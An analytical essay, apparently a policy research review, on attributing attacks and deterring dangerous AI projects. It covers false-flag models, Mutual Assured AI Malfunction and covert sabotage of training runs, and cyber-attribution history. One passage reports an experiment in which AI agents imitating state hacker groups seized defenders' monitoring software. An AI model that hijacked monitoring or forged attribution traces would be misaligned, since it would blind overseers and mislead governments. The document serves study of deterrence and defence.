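A forger would prefer to frame an aggressive suspect that is easy to mimic. Less obviously, it would also prefer one that is easy to detect and identify, because a forgery is less suspicious when more of the suspect's real traces are found. Suppose, in a made-up example, that Birch and a third group, Cedar, each release 100 dangerous models. Birch is careless, so investigators find 80 of its models with traces that point to it, but they find only 20 of Cedar's that way because Cedar is careful. If Alder plants Birch's traces on ten models of its own, it is behind 10 of the 90 models that seem to be Birch's, or 11%. If it plants Cedar's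 traces instead, it is behind 10 of 30, or 33%, so a government that found Cedar's traces would have much more reason to suspect a forgery.

This has a limit, because the more often Alder imitates Birch, the less credible traces pointing to Birch become. Alder may therefore do best to divide its forgeries between several groups. The result also assumes that only one attacker can imitate others. If several could, they would benefit from framing the same victim, and their choice might depend mostly on whom each expected the others to frame.

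Baliga and colleagues don't discuss AI developers, so any match with real ones is an inference. For releases, the best fit is probably a prolific uploader of models with their safety training removed. It is active, works in public and has a recognisable style, and anyone can download and copy its files. A secret government laboratory may be more aggressive, but investigators who have never seen its work wouldn't recognise an imitation. A developer that keeps its weights private is also hard to imitate convincingly, because a forger would need a copy of them.

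Alibaba is a less likely target for framing than it may seem. Anyone can build on its Qwen models, and every investigator knows this, so a model derived from Qwen is weak evidence of who made it. For secret training projects, the best target would be a company or state that governments already suspect and that is known to rent chips through a particular reseller.

AI may make it easier to imitate another attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents public profiles of five state-linked hacker groups. In the ten runs where the agents took over a network, 55–80% of the techniques they used matched the profile. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers who use the same AI tools may become harder to tell apart. If so, framing a particular rival would be less useful, because a rival who is hard to identify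 provides worse cover. The paper also notes that motives and money trails would remain as clues.

### Why a milder punishment can weaken a threat

A government that is unsure of a suspect's guilt may want a milder punishment, so that a mistake does less harm. In the model, this can weaken deterrence. Suppose a government can ban a group from renting chips, which costs the group $100 million. On some scale, the ban is worth 5 to the government if the group is guilty and −5 if it is innocent. When the government is 70% sure of guilt, the ban's expected value is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, so the government imposes it.

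Suppose a new law also allows a fine of $20 million, and the government values fining a guilty group at 4 and an innocent one at −1. If the group is 70% likely to be guilty, the fine is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1, or 2.5, so the government chooses it over the ban. If the evidence is usually about this strong, the group faces a fifth of the penalty it faced before. The government might therefore do better to rule out fines in advance.

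On the other hand, the government can now punish where it previously did nothing. At 40% confidence in a suspect's guilt, a ban would do the government more harm than good, but a fine is still worth imposing. Whether the new law strengthens or weakens deterrence depends on how often the evidence is that weak.

By contrast, adding a harsher punishment to the defender's options never weakens deterrence in the model, because the defender either ignores it or uses it to do more damage. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the spirit of a 2018 American policy that allowed a nuclear response to devastating cyberattacks, though they note that their model leaves out the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

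It also treats a mistaken punishment as a fixed loss with no further consequences. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a shorter essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, imagines how such a mistake could escalate. The United States blames China for a theft that Iran committed and disables Chinese military networks. China attacks the power grid around Washington, and an American missile then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. A government thinking of sabotaging a rival's data centre on doubtful evidence would have to consider the same kind of escalation.

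### Promising to punish, and to hold back

Once an attack has happened, the defender can no longer deter it, so it weighs only the benefit of punishing the culprit against the risk of punishing someone innocent. If it could decide beforehand, it would also count the attacks that a firm threat would prevent, and would usually choose to punish more. Baliga and colleagues prove that when the defender can commit in advance to the best policy, no suspect attacks more often and some may attack less. A government might do this by publishing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. For AI, a law with mandatory penalties might have a similar effect.

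The best policy doesn't always involve punishing more after every kind of evidence. In another of their examples, a single suspect gets 600 opportunities to attack over 1,200 rounds. Weak evidence appears in a third of rounds, whether or not there was an attack. Strong evidence appears after half of all attacks but in only a sixth of the other rounds. The suspect's gain from attacking would be a quarter of its loss from being punished for half of its opportunities, and equal to that loss for the rest.

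Without commitment, the suspect attacks at every opportunity. Attacks are so common that the defender is 50% sure the suspect is guilty even on weak evidence, and 75% sure on strong evidence. The defender punishes half the time in both cases, because its willingness to punish varies. Punishing on weak evidence gives the suspect no reason to hold back, since that evidence is just as likely if the suspect does nothing. Punishing half the time on strong evidence raises the suspect's risk by only a sixth, too little to deter even its less valuable attacks.

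The best commitment is to punish three-quarters of the time on strong evidence and never on weak evidence. Attacking then raises the risk of punishment by a quarter, just enough to make the suspect give up its less valuable opportunities, and attacks fall from 600 to 300. The defender's belief falls to 25% on weak evidence and 50% on strong evidence, because more of the evidence now comes from rounds without an attack. The defender must sometimes punish when it would rather not, and loses slightly more from mistaken punishments than it gains from correct ones, but halving the attacks easily makes up for this.

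Baliga and colleagues use this example to question a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any computer attack from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence about who used it, and the better a threat of punishment deters real attacks, the larger the share of apparent attacks that are false alarms. A rule that punished Malaysia for any dangerous model trained in a Malaysian data centre would have the same weakness.

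They also argue that a defender should direct its extra threats at the suspects who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A stronger threat helps more when a little more risk would change many of a suspect's borderline decisions, and when the evidence clearly distinguishes that suspect's attacks from false alarms. Suppose Birch has a rich sponsor and would release almost any model regardless of the threat, while Alder is a company with customers and a cloud account to lose. A slightly higher risk of punishment would change few of Birch's decisions but perhaps many of Alder's.

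One difficulty with this advice is that a suspect who is easy to identify is a good target for threats but also, according to the result on false flags, a good one to imitate. Baliga and colleagues accordingly say in their essay that a suspect is easier to deter if nobody is trying to mimic it. But neither the essay nor the longer paper analyzes what happens when a defender has committed itself to punishing Alder on certain evidence and Birch can forge that evidence. A firm commitment might encourage the forgery, since the defender would have promised to act before considering who else could have planted the evidence.

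### Threats that nobody can check

A government might also boast about its ability to retaliate. In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, the working paper behind their 2022 article, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) work out when such boasts deter an attacker. In their model, the defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low, and the defender announces one or the other, with no direct penalty for lying. It then receives imperfect evidence about whether an attack took place and decides whether to retaliate.

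The defender can't always be truthful in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every announcement, a weak defender would often gain by claiming to be strong, and in some cases a strong one would gain by pretending to be weak. There are always equilibria in which the attacker ignores the announcements. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium in which the announcements carry some information, because a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one does so only some of the time.

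In one numerical example, these partly informative announcements reduce the chance of an attack from 77.2% to 71.5%, and the defender is better off. Surprisingly, the reduction comes from admissions of weakness. By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks about 41% of the time after an admission of weakness, compared with 87% after a claim of strength. A defender that claims strength then retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker gains little by not attacking. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only on evidence of an attack, and not always then, so the attacker has more to gain by holding back.

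In a second example, the chance of an attack rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, where 1 is the loss from suffering an attack without retaliating. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The expected loss falls because retaliation is less likely to hit an innocent party when attacks are more common, and because the attacks come more often when the defender is strong and gains the most from retaliating.

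This result offers little reassurance to a government worried about AI. It depends on correct retaliation making up for most of the harm of an attack (90% for a strong defender in the example), but punishment would repair little of the damage from a catastrophic release. The defender's evidence is also very poor in both examples, with signs of an attack in 45% or 50% of cases where nothing happened. Because the model has only one attacker, it also can't show whether a boast aimed at one suspect would affect the others.

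### When a victim should keep quiet

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer not to say so. When Israel bombed a nuclear site that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the bombing, let alone blame Israel for it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with what it calls the blame game.

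An attacker first decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it publicly. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. Blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, perhaps because the victim looks weak or the attacker hits back. Saying nothing costs n, for example through public anger. A victim that can't tell which kind of attacker it faces should blame if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above

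v* = (C − n)/(g + C)

With made-up values of 2 for g, 6 for C and 1 for n, the victim should blame the suspect if that chance is above 5/8, or 62.5%. If public anger makes silence more damaging and raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 25%. Public anger can therefore make blaming the suspect the victim's better choice without any new evidence.

A victim always blames an attacker it knows is vulnerable. If it knows the attacker is invulnerable, it assigns blame only when staying silent would hurt it more than speaking, which Edwards and colleagues think was not true for Syria. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, because nothing the victim says can hurt it. In AI, a small country that traced the water-plant model to a government it depends on for chips might reasonably keep quiet, however good its evidence.

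Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution, and would do better to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses from being blamed. An important exception in their analysis is a vulnerable attacker that would lose more from blame than it gains from the attack. It will hold back if it knows the victim is confident enough to blame it, but may go ahead if the victim isn't confident. Better attribution could therefore deter a company that depends on licences and customers.

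Edwards and colleagues also consider peace between two countries that could each attack the other. An accident or a third party's attack can end that peace if the victim blames the other country and the blamed country then finds it worthwhile to attack. Framing an AI developer that has a powerful government behind it could start such a conflict. If only one country is good at attribution, the other is likely to become a victim and may decide to attack first, so Edwards and colleagues suggest that peace would be more stable if both improved.

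### Where the models agree, and what none of them tests

All three models imply that even good attribution won't deter every attack, because some attackers gain too much or have too little to fear. They also imply that a victim can be right not to respond to some attacks. In Baliga and colleagues' model this is because the evidence is weak, while in Edwards and colleagues' model it can be because the victim has no good way to respond.

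The two papers reach different conclusions about whether better attribution makes peace more stable. Edwards and colleagues expect it to do so if both sides get better at attribution, but the North Korean example shows that even between two countries, a better clue can lead to more attacks. The conclusions differ partly because a victim in the blame game either knows what kind of attacker it faces or doesn't, so the model can't include a clue that turns up a quarter of the time.

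None of these papers estimates its model from data. Their numerical examples prove that an effect can happen, but not how often it does. The papers use real incidents as illustrations, and fitting cases that the modelers chose is weak evidence for a model. A proper test would be difficult because it would have to count the attacks that suspects considered and abandoned, as well as those nobody detected. An experimenter could observe all of these in a laboratory game with paid volunteers, but none of the three teams ran one.

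The models also have a single defender, whereas several governments would probably enforce a ban on dangerous AI together. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Making retaliation easier to approve makes the threat more credible but mistaken escalation more likely. In the paper's calculations, a four-member coalition that needs two votes retaliates after a real attack about 92% of the time on average. That average excludes a case in which members vote almost at random, as they might if the evidence were as ambiguous as that from an anonymous upload.

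## Arguments about attribution in proposals to deter dangerous AI projects

The best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects would have states act before a project is finished, whereas a coalition that votes on retaliation acts after the fact. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a country were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the country would dominate them or lose control of the system. If the leading powers can all sabotage one another's projects, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

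The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, with states starting with covert tampering, moving on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested that one trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement.

Deterrence through sabotage requires states to know which AI projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to spy on one another and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of data centres. They also want states to explain in advance what they would respond to, and to keep track of advanced chips. Attribution is also a problem for the victim of sabotage, which has to work out whether anyone was responsible and, if so, who.

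### Identifying the dangerous project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would often misjudge their rivals' projects. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American spies might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Sabotaging the service would then be a response to a false alarm. The spies might also fail to detect a powerful new design for AI models. Arnold's real example of a detection failure is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, which a count of China's chips would not have revealed.

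Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it in time, and that they would have to watch many laboratories, each with several sites. A country in the lead would also have good reason to spread false information that it was behind. A government that knows this may attack on weak evidence because it fears it would lose by waiting for better evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and clearer warnings would reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race. It gives less support to the claim that MAIM's threat would deter a bid for dominance if the United States might well mistake a cloud service for such a bid.

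*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others can monitor it, and the state making the threat can communicate it clearly. That state must also have the ability and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the state under threat must respond to incentives.

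Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers could therefore cross the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this may have begun, since AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI.

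MIRI also argues that the demand for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but the rival has little to fear unless others can already see what it is doing. One way to avoid this problem would be to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which Abecassis compares to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rival AI projects anyway and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say that a vague red line can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

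Spying partly resolves the circularity, because stolen information could support the first threats, though less well if laboratories improved their security. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everybody notices a blackout, whereas a recursion could take place inside a building that looks unchanged. Clear evidence may also affect whether a state is willing to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They think war is more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

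### Do large projects reveal themselves?

Defenders of MAIM can also argue that any project big enough to matter is too big to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can define reliable signs that a rival is close to superintelligence. But she thinks credible threats to the rival's power supply, buildings and access to chips might still influence it.

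The argument works best for a developer that trains models in its own giant data centre. The site would be among the world's largest, and its permits would probably name the developer or a partner. An outsider could learn where the project was, roughly how big it was and who owned it. Learning its purpose would be harder, as Arnold's example of the cloud service shows.

The argument is weaker when a developer rents its chips, as in the water-plant case, and even weaker for small projects. A site with fewer than about 7,700 H100 chips would draw less than 10 megawatts, too little to rank among the world's 500 or so largest data centres. Fine-tuning usually needs far fewer chips, as does much of the research on algorithms that Arnold worries about. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might one day hide large projects underground.

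The recursion that Hendrycks proposes as a red line would be hard to attribute. The AI systems doing the research would be copies of an existing model, and they could run on the same chips that answer customers' questions. A company with a big commercial service could switch part of it to research without building anything. Investigators could use evidence about chips and power to draw up a fairly short list of companies able to do this, but not to determine which of them had started.

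MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Building at that scale would itself be the violation, so a rival wouldn't need to know what the chips were for. The argument that large projects reveal themselves would then hold for most violations. Abecassis concedes that the rule would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

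### Identifying the saboteur

A country under nuclear attack would normally know who had fired. Wildeford and Delaney list this among seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and conclude that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of them, including clear attribution, and may lack the other three. They argue that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that a swarm of autonomous agents might have no clear operator.

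A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article that the proposal concerns attacks on AI projects, not by AI, and that physical strikes on a data centre are attributable. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project to stop it, not to avenge an earlier attack. A government deciding whether to start a project needs to know how likely sabotage is, but not who would carry it out.

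This is a good answer for the builder of a dangerous project. Having many possible saboteurs even strengthens the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that four rivals each have an independent 30% chance of wrecking a project. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In the formal models of punishment, by contrast, having more suspects makes it harder to punish anyone.

But the builder must also believe that its rivals will leave a harmless project alone. Lonergan recounts economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat must come with reassurance that whoever complies will be spared. Fear of retaliation is one of the main things that might stop a state from sabotaging a competitor's harmless project, and retaliation depends on attribution. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with AI models, describes states as constrained by the risk that a victim will identify them.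 Anonymity would free them to sabotage harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

Some proposals would therefore threaten the saboteurs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The government would have a detailed, largely classified plan and a deliberately vaguer public statement. Wildeford and Delaney mention the harsher option of promising massive retaliation for any MAIM attack. If such threats worked, they would protect dangerous projects as well as harmless ones.

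The escalation ladder also depends on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. The rival will get this message only if it recognises the sabotage and knows which state is objecting. Yet the first steps on the ladder are covert, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training is unpredictable enough to give a saboteur cover. A developer that blames a software bug will fix it and start again. The saboteur could privately admit responsibility, but it would lose its anonymity, and another state could falsely claim responsibility too.

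*Against racing to AGI* warns that if better surveillance and security ruled out covert sabotage, and projects could also resist cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The victim of a ballistic attack would have little trouble identifying the attacker, but the attack might start a war.

Sabotage without hacking can also be hard to attribute. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney imagines China covertly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up data centres. The police might catch the criminals without learning who had paid them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for cyber operations started by AI, separating which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It holds that answering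 one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, proof that a Chinese system had corrupted a training run wouldn't show who gave the order.

### A third party, or an accident

Attribution problems are easy to miss in a model with two countries, because a country that is sabotaged has only one suspect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the economy grows most if both cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

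Russia would be an obvious third player. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Suppose Russia corrupts a training run in an American laboratory and leaves traces of a Chinese hacking group, then does the reverse in China. Under MAIM, both forgeries would be easier to believe, because each government would have said beforehand that it was willing to sabotage the other and what would provoke it. Russia would also know from these statements when to act. It might need only one successful forgery, because if the United States secretly retaliated against China, Chinese investigators would find traces of a real American attack.

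Neither Wildeford and Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja work through such a case, though Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could help third parties deceive governments in a crisis. Balassone and colleagues ran an experiment in which AI agents imitated state hacking groups, and their results suggest that a forger would face some obstacles. In eight of the ten successful break-ins, the agents took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control the network, a tactic that was not part of any group's profile. An investigator who knew of this habit might suspect an imitation. The agents also failed in all ten attempts on a simulated military network, so a well-defended laboratory might keep out many forgers.

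A training run may also fail without sabotage. MIRI expects that developers, who monitor a model's performance closely during training, would notice interference and could return to the last good copy. But a developer can notice that a run has gone wrong without knowing why. The unpredictability that hides sabotage can also make an ordinary fault look like sabotage, especially to a government that expects an attack.

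Spying makes this mistake more likely, as another made-up example shows. Of 100 serious training failures in American laboratories, 80 are accidents, 12 are Chinese sabotage and 8 are Russian sabotage disguised as Chinese. Investigators find Chinese-looking traces in 9 of the Chinese cases, all 8 of the Russian ones and 8 of the accidents, where Chinese hackers had broken in only to read files. China committed sabotage in 9 of these 25 cases, or 36%, although its hackers were in the network in 17 of them. If investigators could rule out the accidents, China would be responsible for 9 of the remaining 17 cases, or 53%.

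Repeating the failed part of a training run might help developers tell sabotage from an accident. A random hardware fault probably won't recur, whereas corrupted training data will cause the same trouble again. But so will an honest programming mistake. A saboteur might also have to strike several times. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, and notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A long series of failures would be hard to dismiss as bad luck, though it wouldn't show which country was responsible.

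A false claim of sabotage could do damage too. Delaney points out that China might say it had hidden malicious code in an American model whether or not it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes.

### Vulnerability and resilience

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This is the product of a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China will then cause such a delay through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. For simplicity, Delaney considers only these two countries, so the estimate doesn't separately account for the United States blaming the wrong country. If Russia were behind the sabotage, a deal with China would not end it.

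Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, prefer to make sabotage less damaging. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI companies and infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A government that could recover quickly from an attack would have more time to investigate before responding. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, where participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

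MAIM relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour. Weak security makes it easier for other countries to see what a laboratory is doing and tell whether its project is dangerous, but it also lets more of them break in, which leaves more suspects after an act of sabotage.

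## What the record of cyberattacks shows about attribution

Anyone investigating sabotage at an AI laboratory would begin with methods that governments and security companies have used on computer break-ins since the 1990s. Those investigations give some idea of how good the evidence usually is, how often the first suspect turns out to be innocent, and, to a lesser extent, how culprits respond to being named.

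### From a trace to a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) uses published company reports and interviews with investigators to describe how attribution works in practice. It divides the work into three layers. Technical analysts find out how the intruder got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information into competing explanations of what kind of operation it was and what sort of group ran it. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials decide who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. An investigation can start at any layer. For example, a spy may hear of an operation before any computer shows signs of it.

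Technical analysts usually begin with an "indicator of compromise", such as an internet address or file that they already know to be malicious. They then look for habits, such as the servers and code that intruders reuse to save money. Reused code is much stronger evidence when few people have access to it than when many hackers use it. For example, an espionage program called Duqu shared key modules with the Stuxnet worm, and because few people could have had that code, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both.

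Working hours and language can be clues too. In 2014, the United States indicted five officers of the Chinese army for computer espionage. According to the indictment, their system checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and they switched it off at lunchtime. In an operation called Careto, the servers were in Malaysia, Austria and other countries, but the programmers had named an encryption key after what seemed to be a Spanish obscenity.

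Rid and Buchanan concede that working hours and language are easy to fake. An intruder who wants to look Chinese can work during Chinese office hours. Technical ability is harder to fake. Stuxnet exploited four or five previously unreported software flaws, and its developers knew hard-to-get technical details of the Iranian centrifuges. They would also have needed centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Few governments, and probably nobody else, could have done this, so the list of suspects was short before anyone searched the code for clues to who wrote it.

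Evidence from outside the victim's network often matters more than evidence from inside it. Rid and Buchanan borrow the intelligence term "aperture" for the range of sources that investigators can use. In 1998, a series of intrusions at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, known as Moonlight Maze, at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military intelligence officers joined the investigation the next year and added intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked old overhead pictures of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

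A private company can sometimes get as far with public sources. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was tracking an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records linked the name to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Hartley worked out from the military hats and buildings in the pictures that the office was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that two other leading security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into individual hackers.

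Certainty usually falls as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. They can often prove how an intruder got in, but they have to judge the intruder's motive and employer, and prejudice can affect that judgement. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists were behind the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered it, because they expected to find Iranian involvement.

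This is awkward for formal models of deterrence, which treat belief in a suspect's guilt as a number. Rid and Buchanan deny that any technical routine can calculate attribution, and warn that mathematical abstraction can hide a lack of insight. Baliga and colleagues object that Rid and Buchanan concentrate on technical inputs and leave out strategy, since the right conclusion also depends on how often each suspect can be expected to attack. Both criticisms seem fair. Investigators can rarely defend a figure such as 56%, but they can't avoid estimating how likely a suspect was to attack in the first place. Rid and Buchanan also want investigators to report their conclusions in words of probability, such as "likely", which are a rough version of the numerical probabilities used in the models.

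### Are serious attacks easier to attribute?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as attacks become more serious. Attackers can easily stay anonymous when their targets have little value. Someone whose password is stolen rarely hires an investigator, and the police have thousands of similar cases. An attack on a valuable and well-guarded target needs more preparation and more steps inside the victim's network, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. The victim is also willing to spend much more to find and punish the culprit. So the many petty attacks that go unpunished are weak evidence of whether a government could deter a devastating one.

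According to Rid and Buchanan, investigators are scarce, and organisations usually assign them according to how much damage an intrusion caused. If it did no obvious harm, a company or even a government agency may never look for its source.

But the argument depends on the victim noticing the attack and having enough time to investigate it. Stuxnet went unnoticed for years, although its target was extremely valuable to Iran. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious crisis, leaders may have to act before investigators have finished.

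The published record may also make attackers look clumsier than they are. Rid and Buchanan say that adversaries "reliably make mistakes", and that most of the convincing evidence in their cases came from such mistakes. But if only 40 of 100 intruders made a revealing mistake, and investigators solved and published only those 40 cases, every published case would contain a mistake, just as it would if all 100 intruders had been careless.

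### Six cases

The table shows how six of the incidents that Baliga and colleagues mention were resolved. Some details come from official documents and the companies that investigated.

| Case | First explanation | Who was responsible | Time taken | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | 22 days from the alert to the FBI to the house searches | A wiretap and confessions |
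| Theft of Democratic Party emails, 2016 | Russia, though "Guccifer 2.0" claimed to be a lone Romanian | Russian military intelligence | Almost four months from the first public accusation to the US government's | Intelligence, and later records of what the officers did online |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | North Korea, on planted clues | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks until American officials told the press | Unpublished intelligence, and a forgery in the code |
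| Russian use of Iranian tools, 2019 | The tools were Russian | Russian hackers using Iranian hackers' tools | Almost two years | Records of who installed the tools and who used them later |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Faulty parts, bad engineering or saboteurs at home | The United States and Israel, according to press reports | More than four years from the earliest known version to discovery | Copies that spread outside Iran |
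| Democratic Party voter database, 2018 | Russia | Testers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party | About two days | The people behind the test came forward |

The clearest case of a wrong first suspect is Solar Sunrise, a series of intrusions into at least 11 American military systems in February 1998. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the only internet gateways into Iraq.

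The case against Iraq rested mostly on timing. Emirnet was a way into Iraq, but anybody could route traffic through it. The method of attack didn't help identify the attacker either, because people had been using the same software flaw all over the network community for about a year, according to a memo from the FBI's director to the attorney general (Freeh 1998). Both clues were consistent with a teenager acting out of boredom, and officials might have considered that possibility sooner if tensions with Iraq had been lower.

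The FBI learned of the intrusions on 3 February, and agents searched the homes of two boys in California on 25 February. A court-ordered wiretap had supplied some of the evidence for the search warrant. Both boys confessed in front of their parents and gave information about the Israeli, who had mentored them.

Investigators also needed help from people who had done nothing wrong. The intruders had reached the military computers through several others with different owners, including machines at Harvard. The university handed over its records on 13 February. A civilian who discovered that somebody had been using their computer to break into military machines went to the Air Force, where an agent asked them to stop the computer from deleting its old logs. Investigators tracing the water-plant model would need similar cooperation from the host, the reseller and the data centre, across three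 countries.

On 14 June 2016, CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russian intelligence for that year's theft of the Democratic National Committee's files. Guccifer 2.0 appeared online the next day to claim that CrowdStrike was wrong. Baliga and colleagues describe the theft as a case in which the authorities first blamed a lone Romanian hacker, but this order of events suggests otherwise. According to an American indictment of 12 Russian officers in July 2018, somebody using a Russian military intelligence server in Moscow had searched the web for several English phrases a few hours before they appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post.

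The Romanian was therefore a cover story for a crime that investigators had already solved. Such a story can be useful even if no investigator believes it, because it may still lead journalists and voters to doubt the official account. Such doubt would matter for AI if a government had to persuade its allies before punishing anyone.

Russian officers tried to make their cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. They used North Korean IP addresses and altered the malicious program to include a hidden record copied from a North Korean hacking group's software. Kaspersky reported in March 2018 that this record, which lists the software used to build a program, exactly matched the group's but did not fit the rest of the code. It is encouraging that investigators caught this forgery, but nobody can count the forgeries that went undetected because they fit the code.

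In late 2017, British officials described two hacking tools as the work of a Russian group called Turla. In October 2019, British and American agencies announced that the tools were very probably Iranian and that Turla had taken them over. In some instances, a tool was installed on a victim's computer from an address linked to the Iranian hackers, and Turla later used it from its own address. Baliga and colleagues treat the takeover as an attempt to hide behind Iran's reputation. It may also have been ordinary theft, since the Iranian hackers had already broken into places that Turla wanted to enter.

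Iran did not know it had a cyberattack to attribute until researchers in Europe discovered Stuxnet, which was designed to do damage only at Natanz but had infected computers all over the world. If it had not spread, Iran might have gone on blaming its suppliers for longer. Analysts later found that early versions had existed since November 2005, almost five years before the main version was discovered in July 2010.

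The 2018 false alarm was the easiest to settle because the people who caused it were on the same side as the supposed victim and had every reason to admit it. A rival country's AI laboratory could also say that its training run was for weather forecasting, but others might not believe it.

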